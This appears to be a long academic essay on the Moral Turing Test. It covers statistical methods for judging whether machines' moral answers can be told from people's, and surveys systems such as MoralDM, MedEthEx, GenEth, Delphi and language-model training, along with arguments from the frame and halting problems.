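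The sensitivity index, or d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory measures how well a judge can tell machine answers from human ones, separately from how readily the judge says "machine". It assumes that each answer strikes the judge as more or less machine-like, and that the judge says "machine" whenever this impression is strong enough. The impressions from human answers form one bell curve and those from machine answers another. The index is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At zero, the curves coincide and the judge can't tell the sources apart.

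To calculate it, take the share of machine answers that judges call "machine" (the hit rate) and the share of human answers that they call "machine" (the false-alarm rate). Convert each into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and subtract:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

If judges call 70% of the machine's answers and 40% of the human answers "machine", the z-scores are 0.524 and −0.253, and the difference between them, d′, is about 0.78. More suspicious judges might call 90% of the machine's answers and 69% of the human ones "machine". They catch many more machine answers, but their d′ is also about 0.78, so they are no better at telling the two apart. In the GPT-4 test, the rates were 50.3% and 34%, which gives a d′ of about 0.42. The judges therefore had some ability to detect the machine, even though they identified only about half of its answers.

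A perfect score would make d′ infinite, so experimenters usually adjust the rates slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of answers, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

The index also helps check whether training makes judges better or only more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts studied 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Their d′ rose by 0.36, with no significant change in their readiness to say "AI", although the imbalance could have taught them to say it more often. The study used images, and training might do more or less for judging moral answers.

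For a paired choice, d′ is √2 times the z-score of the share of correct answers, if the judge doesn't favour one position. A judge with a d′ of 0.78 would get about 71% of pairs right. In the 70% and 40% example, where answers are presented singly, the same judge would average only 65%, because comparing two answers side by side is easier. A score of 65% with single answers can therefore represent the same ability as 71% with pairs.

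The wording of the question also affects how well people can tell the answers apart. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people had a d′ of 0.77 when asked to find GPT-5's answer in a pair but only 0.27 when asked to find the human's, although the two tasks are logically equivalent.

Judges can also see a difference and misread it. In *A Turing Test for Crowds* (2019), people watched six pairs of videos, each with one real and one simulated crowd, and tried to pick the real one. Someone guessing would get all six wrong about once in 64 attempts, but 36% of participants did. They could tell the two kinds of crowd apart but mistook the simulated ones for real. The simulation still passes under the usual rule, which requires only that judges do no better than chance. The same is true of GPT-4.5, which judges picked as the human 73% of the time. A test of indistinguishability must therefore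 count accuracy far below chance as a failure, as well as accuracy far above it.

### Why failing to beat chance is not enough

Experimenters often say that a machine has passed when judges' accuracy is "not significantly different" from 50%. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes this as a basic misinterpretation, because such a result means only that the experiment has not found a difference, perhaps because the experiment was too small. When GPT-4.5 played without its persona against the Prolific participants, judges identified it in 44 of 76 games, or 58%. Jones and Bergen counted the model as indistinguishable from humans because the judges did not do significantly better than guessing. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 69%, so the judges may have been guessing or quite good at identifying the model.

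Jones and Bergen sensibly included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Judges identified it 77% of the time, so they were at least paying attention. But ELIZA is much easier to notice than a subtle difference between two good answers. A better check would use a machine that differs from people only slightly and in a known way.

A very large experiment can detect differences that few people would care about. With 11,000 judgements, an accuracy of 51% is significantly better than chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) makes this point about its own trials, which numbered more than eleven thousand. If a machine passes whenever judges fail to beat chance, organisers can make the test easier by recruiting fewer judges or harder by recruiting more.

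In an equivalence test, which Lakens explains in *Equivalence Tests* (2017), the experimenter chooses the smallest difference that would matter and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) stresses that the experimenter must set this margin before the experiment. The machine passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy lies inside the margin.

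Suppose the margin is 5 points, so that accuracy must lie between 45% and 55%. Judges would average 55% if they recognised the machine in one pair in ten and guessed the rest, or if one judge in ten recognised it every time and the others guessed. Organisers have to decide whether that is acceptable, and should look at each judge's accuracy as well as the average. Bare decisions are again a poor test, because if more than 90% of people give the machine's answer to every question, even an ideal judge can't reach 55%, and the machine is bound to be within the margin.

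### How many judgements a pass requires

For a paired choice, the number of independent judgements needed is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a machine to 5% if judges' true accuracy is 55%. The 1.282 gives the machine an 80% chance of passing if judges are guessing. The 0.25 is the variance of a guess that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and 0.05 is the margin. With 860 judgements, the confidence interval extends about 2.8 points each way, so the machine passes if the observed accuracy is between 47.8% and 52.2%. If judges' true accuracy were 52%, organisers would need about 1,700 judgements for the same 80% chance of passing.

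These figures assume that each answer comes from a different judge. Usually each judge gives several, and a judge who gets one pair right is more likely to get the next one right, so ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of ten people. The number of answers needed therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per judge and ρ is the correlation in correctness between two answers from the same judge. With ten answers per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the number needed nearly doubles.

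| Margin around 50% | Independent judgements | Judgements at ten per judge, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | about 2,380 | about 4,520 |
| 5 points | about 860 | about 1,630 |
| 7 points | about 440 | about 830 |
| 10 points | about 215 | about 410 |

*BEAGLE* (2026), a paper on software that imitates students' work, shows how much depends on these choices. In its Turing test, 71 judges gave 852 verdicts and were right in 450, or 52.8%. The difference from chance was not significant (p = 0.053), but one more correct verdict would have made it significant. The experimenters also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 on d′, and the software passed with a d′ of 0.15. For an unbiased judge, that margin corresponds to about 56% accuracy. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the software would have failed, because the 90% interval for accuracy reaches 55.6%. The calculation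 also treated all 852 verdicts as independent, although each judge gave 12 on average. A correlation of only 0.05 between verdicts from the same judge would probably have made the software fail even with the original margin.

Experimenters can report results for several margins to guard against choosing a convenient one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compares models with one another, uses 5 points and repeats the test with 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* instead reports the smallest margin that its data would support. For *BEAGLE*, the smallest margin would be about 5.6 points, and readers could decide whether that is close enough.

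When each judge answers several times, experimenters can give each judge a single accuracy score and compare the scores with 50%, as Garcia and colleagues did. But judges also share scenarios. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, 286 people each judged the same ten pairs, giving 2,860 judgements on only ten moral questions. The share of judges who identified the machine ranged from 58% on one pair to 82% on another. More judges would make each of those ten figures more precise but wouldn't show how people would do on an eleventh question. Meincke and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for differences between dilemmas as well as between judges. Similarly, if a nursing home tests its robot only on refused tablets, adding judges won't show how the robot's decisions would compare in other situations.

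## How have designers tried to build machines that decide as people do?

Designers of artificial moral agents usually sort their methods by where the moral standards come from. In top-down design, they choose a theory or a set of rules and write it into the program. In bottom-up design, the machine learns how to decide from examples, or from rewards and penalties, and nobody gives it a principle. Hybrid design combines the two. (The labels are not quite universal: Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, use "top-down" for training and "bottom-up" for fixed rules.)

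A top-down designer of the nursing home's care robot might write the rule "never medicate a competent adult in secret". A bottom-up designer might show the robot thousands of cases in which patients refused tablets, along with what carers did in each. A hybrid designer might specify in advance what matters, such as the patient's wishes and health, and let the robot learn from carers how to weigh these things.

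Designers have also disagreed about whose decisions to copy. Some wanted a machine to choose what most people choose, and others wanted it to choose what an ethicist would recommend. Only the first approach aims directly at passing the MTT. A machine that copies ethicists might fail because its decisions are recognisably better than those of the people it is compared with.

### A robot that simulates consequences

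In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a top-down machine that evaluates actions by their results. Before their small wheeled robot acts, a program called the consequence engine simulates each available action and predicts what will happen to the robot and to anyone nearby. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options. The program rates the danger of each option from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

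| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the person. Here it goes right and accepts the collision.

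In the experiment, a second robot stood in for the person. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A tracking system gave the first robot its position, but the second robot couldn't detect it. Every half second, a laptop simulated about 30 possible actions, each over the next ten seconds.

In three sets of trials by Winfield, Blum and Liu, the robot always steered around the hole when it was alone, and always intercepted the other robot when only one was heading for the hole. When two robots were heading for the hole from equal distances, it saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. The rule did not favor either robot, so it tried to rescue both until it was too late. Winfield (2014) calls this dithering in *On internal models, part 2*. The robot succeeded when small differences in starting position or timing let it detect one robot's danger first.

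A person would probably have gone for one of them and hoped to reach the other, so an observer could easily have spotted the machine by its dithering. The designers could fix this with a tie-breaking rule, but they would have to anticipate every such gap. They tested the robot on one kind of hazard in a space they had mapped beforehand, and did not compare it with people. Winfield does not claim that the robot is ethical in any sense a philosopher would accept. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield and colleagues quote a moral philosopher who allowed only that the robot could attend to "one kind of moral consideration".

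In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories. One robot guarded a prisoner of war and used rules about what is forbidden, permitted or obligatory to decide whether to hit back when attacked. Another declined instructions that would damage it. A third sat in on conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. It could detect that the patient was shouting or had stood up to leave, and warn the adviser that a medicine had caused a reaction before. This third robot's work is close to the care robot's, but its designers had chosen in advance the few events it could respond to.

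### MoralDM and what people actually choose

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues designed MoralDM to reproduce people's choices, including those that don't save the most lives. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008) starts from findings in psychology. In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to starving refugees in one camp. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants did not divert the convoy.

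Some psychologists explain this by sacred values, which are things, such as human life, that people refuse to trade for anything else. When a sacred value is at stake, people pay less attention to numbers and would rather do nothing than violate it.

MoralDM handles the convoy in several steps. A researcher first rewrites the story in simplified English, and a language program turns it into logical statements with some human help. MoralDM checks these against a store of 1.2 million everyday facts and a list of sacred values for the culture in question. It then adds up the lives: diverting the convoy scores 900 (1,000 saved minus 100 lost), and leaving it alone scores −900. Next it decides whether the two totals are close enough to treat as equal. The test uses a number k between 0 and 1:

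A and B are close if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

For example, 1,000 and 100 are close only if k is at least 0.9. A high k makes the program less sensitive to numbers, and a sacred value raises k. For the convoy, k rises from 0 to 1, MoralDM treats the totals as close, and it picks the option that doesn't violate the sacred value, which is to leave the convoy alone. Without a sacred value, it would simply pick the higher total. (The formula as printed can't give this result, because 900 and −900 are 1,800 apart, which is more than k × 900 for any allowed k.)

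A separate part of the program reasons by analogy, comparing the new dilemma with every one it has already solved. The convoy dilemma resembles one about moving road-safety money from an area where it saves 50 lives a year to one where it would save 200. MoralDM had left the money where it was, so the analogy also favours not redirecting the convoy. If rules and analogy disagree, MoralDM follows the rules, and if neither gives an answer, it makes no decision.

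Dehghani and colleagues compared MoralDM's choices with those of human subjects on dilemmas from two psychology studies. They report that MoralDM could account for the studies' results and that it improved as it accumulated solved cases. This comes closer to the MTT than the robot experiments do, because ordinary participants' choices were the standard. But matching the most popular choice on a few dilemmas is the easiest version of the test, and nobody tried to tell MoralDM's answers from a person's. MoralDM also didn't have to identify the moral problem from an ordinary description.

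The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists MoralDM as a top-down approach, although MoralDM's library of past cases is a bottom-up element. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015), Blass and Forbus pointed out that comparing each new dilemma with every case in the library soon takes too much computation, and explored using generalisations that combine similar cases.

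### MedEthEx and one kind of refusal

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built MedEthEx with Chris Armen in the mid-2000s for one type of dilemma. In it, a competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx, a hybrid system, uses three duties from medical ethics: respect for the patient's autonomy, non-maleficence (not harming the patient) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The theory doesn't specify which duty should take priority when they conflict, so the program learns that from cases.

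Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic, which would prevent serious harm, only because of a fear of injections.

| | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to change the patient's mind | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Accept the refusal | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Difference | −2 | +4 | +4 |

Trying again scores −1 for autonomy because it intrudes on the patient's autonomy a little. Accepting the refusal scores only +1 because a decision based on an irrational fear is not fully autonomous. MedEthEx subtracts the second row from the first and checks the differences against the rule it has learned. The rule is to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would either harm the patient at all or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The antibiotic case meets these conditions, so MedEthEx recommends trying again.

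The program does not add up the differences. If the same patient refused because of a long-standing religious belief, the refusal would be fully autonomous. Accepting it would score +2 for autonomy, and the differences would be −3, +4 and +4. They would still add up to +5 in favour of trying again, but the program would recommend accepting, because under its rule no amount of medical benefit justifies challenging a fully autonomous refusal.

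The Andersons and Armen found the rule with inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule that fits a set of examples. They gave the program four cases with the right answers, and the same four with the actions swapped as wrong answers. The program started with the hypothesis that every action is better than every other, and narrowed it until it fitted the four right answers and excluded the four wrong ones. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases with these duties and scores, and the rule also gave the right answer in the 14 they had not given the program.

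The Andersons took the right answers from a discussion of similar cases by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that ethicists agreed on them. They also thought the program had found a principle that nobody had stated before. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a person makes many of the moral judgments before the program starts. Somebody must decide whether fear of injections makes a refusal less than fully autonomous and how much harm the infection could do, and MedEthEx collects these judgments by asking its user questions.

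The builders used the same rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. A doctor enters when each dose is due, how much harm or loss of benefit a missed dose could cause, and how many hours each would take. The case for a reminder grows stronger as time passes, and EthEl issues one when the rule favours it. If the patient still refuses, EthEl contacts the doctor once the possible harm or loss of benefit becomes serious enough.

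EthEl would probably let the man in the nursing home skip one blood-pressure tablet and report him if he kept refusing. It would never hide the tablet in his yoghurt, because that isn't one of its options. If his speech were slurred, EthEl would not respond to that, because the doctor's entries cover only the medicine.

### GenEth and the ethical Turing test

The Andersons' next system, GenEth, was meant to help ethicists develop principles for other areas. An ethicist enters a case, lists the features that matter and says which action is right. If two cases have the same listed features but different right answers, the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes them. GenEth then searches for a principle that fits all the cases, much as MedEthEx did.

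The Andersons thought that comparing a machine's behaviour with that of ordinary people, as the comparative MTT does, set too low a standard. They proposed an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choices with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about situations such as medication reminders, refused treatment and assisted driving. Their answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%.

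Winfield and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. It was lowest on questions about whether to accept a patient's refusal or try to change the patient's mind, the dilemma on which MedEthEx's builders had assumed a consensus.

The 88% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the ethicists agreed with one another. If four of them choose one answer and the fifth chooses another, no machine can agree with more than 80% of the panel on that question. GenEth might therefore have done about as well as another ethicist would. But it had learned its principles from ethicists' judgments, so some agreement was to be expected. The test also differs from Turing's game because nobody has to identify the machine, so a program could agree with every ethicist even if its answers were easy to tell from a person's.

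### Learning to trade profit for fairness

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Julia Haas argues that this is also a good way to study human moral thinking, and that designers could use the results to build machines that pass the MTT. In 2020, she described in detail an example in which a program in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares, learns to trade off profit against fair dealing.

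The example draws on the Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the second accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money.

Suppose the sum is £10, and the other player accepts an offer of £2 half the time, £4 in 95% of games and £5 always. A program that offers £2 keeps £8 if the other player accepts, so it earns £4 on average. Offering £4 earns it £5.70 on average, and offering £5 always earns it £5. A program rewarded only for profit will therefore learn to offer £4, which looks reasonably fair. If the designer adds a reward worth £1 for an equal split, offering £5 becomes worth £6, and the program will learn to offer £5 instead.

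An observer who sees only the £4 offers can't tell whether the program gives fairness any weight. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), including Haas, proposed watching how a program behaves as it has to give up more to do good. In their experiment, programs whose rewards took account of others' interests kept helping more than self-interested ones did as the sacrifice grew. Suppose the other player in the £10 game starts accepting £2 every time. The profit-only program will switch to offering £2 and keep £8. The program with the £1 reward will do the same, because an equal split is worth only £6 to it, £5 plus the reward. A designer would have to set the reward above £3 to keep the offers at £5.

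Haas's example was a theoretical proposal for one kind of situation, and Haas did not put a trained program in front of judges.

Other researchers have since developed the approach. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, learning programs play the Ultimatum Game against a model of a human player, which is cheaper and faster than recruiting people. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark for learning programs that must respect a hierarchy of moral rules over a sequence of decisions.

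### Delphi and the verdicts of the crowd

Other designers had machines learn directly from people's moral verdicts. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested that household robots search the web for opinions and imitate millions of people instead of following a few ethicists. A year later, Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die. It gave plausible answers to new cases, but Guarini concluded that a machine would also need principles, partly to revise what it had learned.

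Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They further trained an existing language model on about 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly about everyday situations. A user typed in a short description, and Delphi returned a short verdict. It answered that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save your child is okay, and killing one to please your child is wrong. People who checked its verdicts on test cases accepted about 92%, compared with 52% for the language model GPT-3 without special training. But members of the public soon found strange answers, including approval of genocide if it made everybody happy.

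Zeerak Talat and colleagues argued in 2022 that Delphi had a more basic problem than occasional mistakes. It was trained on what some people thought about brief descriptions, but it presented its output as a verdict on what is right. Combining many people's judgments into one answer also hid their disagreements, and the descriptions left out context that a person would want before judging. Delphi's makers replied that they had built it to study how well a machine could describe people's moral judgments, not to give advice.

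The objection that common opinion may be wrong matters a great deal if people use Delphi for guidance. It matters less for the MTT, which tests only whether a machine's answers resemble people's. The objection about disagreement applies to both. It matters for the MTT because a judge who knows that the machine always sides with the majority can identify it more easily when people are more evenly split.

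### How present language models get their moral answers

By 2020, two decades of work on artificial moral agents had not produced one that could replace human judgment in difficult, surprising or ambiguous situations. Today's general-purpose language models at least attempt an answer in almost any situation. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, published in 2025, tests such models on cases about patient autonomy, the kind MedEthEx specialised in. Unlike MedEthEx, these models don't require the user to turn the case into scores.

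Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text that includes novels, advice columns, court judgments, philosophy and forum arguments. To predict what comes after "he hid the tablet in her yoghurt, which was", the model has to learn how people write about deception and care. Nobody gives it a moral theory at this stage, so *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) classes the training of language models as entirely bottom-up.

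Even this first stage doesn't give the model a fair sample of human decisions. Some people write far more than others, and people write more about quarrels than about uneventful kindness. A carer who accepts a refusal and comes back later may never write about it. The model therefore learns what people tend to write about such situations, which may differ from what they do.

A model at this stage will continue a cruel character's speech as readily as a kind one's. Developers therefore train it on sample conversations with answers they approve of. In a common next step, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. This reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

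P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. In the ideal case, each answer ends up with a probability proportional to

earlier probability × e^(score ÷ β)

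where β is the strength of the penalty.

This can pull a model away from what people would say. Suppose 10% of carers would hide the tablet, and a model has learned to give that answer 10% of the time. The people comparing answers prefer "don't hide it" 88% of the time, which is a gap of 2. With β set to 1, training multiplies the odds against hiding the tablet by e², or about 7.4, raising them from 9 to 1 to about 67 to 1. The model now answers that it would hide the tablet only about 1.5% of the time. Training has unintentionally made its answers more uniform than either the carers' answers or the preferences of the people comparing them.

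The people who compare answers also have a different task from the carers, which is to choose the answer they would like an assistant to give, often under the developer's guidelines. A tired carer might write "just put it in his yoghurt, everyone does", while an assistant trained to be careful will probably mention consent and suggest talking to the nurse. Many people would consider the assistant's advice better, but it makes the machine easier to recognise.

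Developers now add written principles as well. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and a model also does some of the comparing that people did before. In 2024, OpenAI described a way to train models to reason about its written safety policies before they answer. These additions mean that the training is no longer purely bottom-up. *Learning Machine Morality* had argued for such hybrids on the grounds that they would be easier to control and interpret than systems that learn everything from examples.

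Anyone can read MedEthEx's rule and work out what it will recommend for each of its 18 cases. However, a reader can't calculate a language model's answer from its written principles, because they influence billions of numerical settings through training. Instructions in a conversation, such as to answer as a tired carer would, can also change the answer, because the model first learned from text by many kinds of people.

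## Why is a match across many situations harder than good decisions in a restricted one?

MedEthEx had to be right about only 18 cases, and its builders could check every one. On a single evening shift, a care robot might meet refused tablets, a quarrel between two residents, a daughter who wants to read her father's notes, and situations nobody thought to list. Several authors have argued that machines have limits that would stop them from coping as people do with such an open range of situations. Those limits count against passing the MTT only if they would make the machine go wrong where people don't, or in a different way. People may share some of them, and a shared limit doesn't help a judge pick out the machine.

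### Complete descriptions and the frame problem

In 1949, the logician Arthur Prior wrote that anyone could automatically infer a present obligation from a complete description of the situation and a complete account of the relevant moral rules, if such knowledge were ever attainable. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, apply this idea to the Moral Turing Test and argue that no designer can give a machine either the complete description or the complete rules.

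To conclude that it should accept the man's refusal of his tablet, the care robot would have to know that the tablet makes him dizzy, but also that he isn't confused tonight, that nobody has already given him a dose, that the doctor hasn't changed the prescription since lunch, and so on without end. This is a form of the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while trying to represent the effects of actions in logic. If a robot moves a cup, somebody has to tell the program that the cup is now somewhere else, and also that the door is still open and the walls are still white. Philosophers use the name more broadly, for the problem of finding the facts that matter to a decision without going through all the facts that don't.

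Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that engineers must settle for a restricted domain and a limited region of space and time, such as medication on one ward for one night. For reasoning inside it, they propose a logic in which the future branches. The present situation leads to two possible situations tomorrow, and each of those can continue in two ways, which gives four possible courses of events. The machine evaluates these courses and reasons about them with symbols for "it is possible that" (M), "it is obligatory that" (O) and "it will be the case after a time x that" (F(x)). One of the formulas they discuss is

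O F(x) p → M F(x) p

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm use what they call the Kantian principle: if p ought to be true after a time x, then it is possible that p will be true by then. If the man takes his tablet in no possible future, the robot can't have a duty to ensure that he does. They also mention a stranger principle, named after the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, that anything impossible is forbidden. They leave open which of these principles a machine should have.

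The Kantian principle that "ought" implies "can" makes imitation harder in a way they don't discuss. A robot without arms has no duty to catch a falling man, but a carer beside him does. So a robot and a carer with identical moral rules would still behave differently in some situations. In a restricted domain, a designer can avoid this problem by choosing tasks that both can perform.

This logic can only organise the possibilities that somebody has put into it. If no branch includes a stroke, the robot will never derive a duty to listen for slurred speech. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think one can always find a case, outside the context a system was designed for, in which it fails the MTT.

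The main illustration in Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's paper comes from the film *I, Robot* (2004). A robot can rescue only one of two people from a river, Detective Spooner or a 12-year-old girl. It calculates that Spooner is more likely to survive and saves him. Spooner is sure that a person would have tried to save the girl. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm connect this with the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who thought that because people depend on one another's trust, they face a demand to act for the sake of the particular person in front of them. On this view, a calculation can't replace concern for that person, even if its result is defensible.

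However, the robot in the film had enough information. It used a different standard from Spooner's, and a designer could change that standard by giving children more weight. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm would answer that another unacceptable result would then turn up, and that designers would have to keep revising the system. That is plausible but unproven, since it rests on experience with rules and a scene from a film. They also concede that humans are "faced with the very same fact", since people too have to revise principles that turn out to be wrong in real life, and that the limitation may therefore not disqualify a machine from passing the MTT. This concession is hard to reconcile with their claim, one page earlier, that human ethics is in principle beyond any formal system.

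A machine can be caught once and still pass the MTT, because the result depends on how often judges are right. Suppose the robot does something no person would do in one situation out of a thousand. If a judge sees 50 situations chosen at random, such a situation will come up in only about 5% of tests. But a judge who can ask about anything can search for one, and the obvious place to look is just outside the situations the designers had in mind. Judges can't do this if the organisers restrict the test to refused tablets.

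### Deciding which facts matter

Stahl (2004) also argues, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, that any situation contains endless facts that could affect a moral judgement, and that no algorithm can decide in advance which of them are relevant. For example, if somebody pushes an old lady off the pavement onto the street, whether this was wrong depends on facts that the description leaves out. Perhaps a skater was about to hit her, or she had asked for a push. The person who pushed her may have wanted her to die under a lorry, or may have been startled by a bird.

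Stahl thought that people can decide because they are part of the situation and have learned what things mean by growing up among others. He relied on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Computers took no part in that use, so Stahl thought they processed data without understanding it. He expected that a machine would need a body, emotions and the ability to learn before it could pick up meanings as people do, and he thought a computer was unlikely to pass the Moral Turing Test "any time soon".

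Stahl explicitly limited his argument to the computers of his day. He also conceded that if a computer passed the ordinary Turing test, there would be no good reason to think it couldn't pass the moral one. GPT-4.5, which has no body and had no childhood, has since passed for human in five-minute conversations. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing in which people blame, excuse and explain themselves, which is much of the language use that Stahl thought computers had no access to. A current model given the example of the old lady will usually reply that the answer depends on why the person pushed her.

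His argument has more force against a machine that has to act, because nobody has picked out the relevant facts for it. A robot on the ward receives hours of sound and video, and a slurred word lasts less than a second. A designer could list in advance the warning signs to check for when a patient refuses tablets, such as slurred speech, fever or a recent dose, but nobody could write such a list for everything that might happen on the shift.

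Experienced carers also miss things, so the robot would stand out only if it missed different things. For example, it might notice every late dose but overlook a resident who has gone unusually quiet.

### The halting problem

Some authors have looked for a limit that could be proved mathematically. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is called the halting problem. Suppose such a program, A, existed. We could use it to build a second program, B, which takes the text of any program as input and runs A to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If A outputs yes, B loops forever, and if A outputs no, B stops. Now suppose B is given its own text. If B stops, A must have output yes, so B loops. If B loops, A must have output no, so B stops. Both cases are contradictions,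 so A can't exist.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) turns this into a moral dilemma. An engineer with a villainous past has written the software for a railway switch and hands over all the code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe, and must keep her in custody if any input would make it send a train into a group of workers. One choice is clearly right, the guard has all the information, and nothing depends on luck. Yet no program can make the right choice for every possible piece of switch software.

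For any program, an engineer can write switch software that takes an input of n digits, runs the program for n steps, and causes the crash if the program has stopped by then. If the program eventually stops, a long enough input will cause the crash; otherwise, no input will. A guard that could always recognise dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem. The switch software itself always finishes quickly, so it wouldn't help the guard if the engineer promised that it contained no endless loops.

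Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how well a human guard would do. Neither people nor robots can solve their three simpler dilemmas. One has only bad options, one depends on whether a villainess changes her mind, and one depends on a rusted switch that nobody knows about. A person who checked the engineer's code by hand would also make mistakes. The theorem would apply to people too unless human judgment can do something that no computer program can, and the theorem gives no reason to believe that it can. If a judge handed the code to a carer and to the care robot, both would probably say that they couldn't tell.

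They also admit that the impossible cases might be rare. Their theorem rules out a guard that is right about every piece of software, but a guard could still be right about nearly all the software that anyone writes. To reduce the problem in practice, one of their recommendations is to make producers supply a proof, in a form that a computer can check, that their software does what it should. A program can always finish checking such a proof, but an honest engineer who had no proof would have to wait.

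Passamonti (2024) makes a bolder argument from the same theorem in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*. Passamonti holds that a moral agent must be able to analyse new information and make new decisions in all scenarios. In the main example, an autonomous drone with three moral commitments inferred from experience is considering a strike when the presence of human shields forces it to reassess. By Turing's theorem, no checking machine could determine with certainty, for every artificial agent and every piece of new information, whether the agent will reach a decision or go on calculating. Passamonti adds that the drone decides in a significantly different way from a human operator.

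The halting problem doesn't show that machines can't be moral agents. No single method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, but that doesn't imply that any particular program will run for ever. The drone's designers could add a timer and a default, so that if the drone hasn't decided within ten seconds, it doesn't strike. That drone always reaches a decision, though it might be a bad one for reasons unrelated to the halting problem. Human operators sometimes freeze too, and they often rely on a default when they run out of time.

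### Too many options and too few examples

Many moral problems have an answer that a program could find in principle, but only after an impractical amount of work. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Some ingredients taste good separately and terrible together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are more than a billion combinations, and considering one per second would take about 34 years. Each additional ingredient doubles the number. A care robot with 30 optional tasks in an evening would also have about a billion plans to compare if each task affected how much good the others did.

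Stenseke finds problems of this kind in consequentialist, deontological and virtue-based approaches, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. But a human carer can't compare a billion plans either, and Stenseke says in a later doctoral thesis that these results probably apply to humans too. The thesis lists three "grand challenges" for computational approaches to morality: morality is difficult, it has many sides, and people disagree about it.

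People rely on shortcuts, such as helping whoever is calling loudest. A machine that uses different shortcuts could decide equally well, or better, and still be easy to recognise as a machine. To match people, it would need their shortcuts and the mistakes they cause.

A story in Stenseke's thesis shows how a method that works in one situation can fail in another. A town receives three robots. One of them, KantBot, follows moral rules, and when a fire breaks out it begins evacuating people while another, Benthamizer, is still calculating the consequences. But KantBot refuses to keep a surprise party secret, because that would involve lying. The town sends it back for an upgrade, and it returns more thoughtful but too slow for emergencies. If the town had used the original KantBot only for fires, it would have been a good fire warden and nobody would have discovered its problem with keeping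 secrets.

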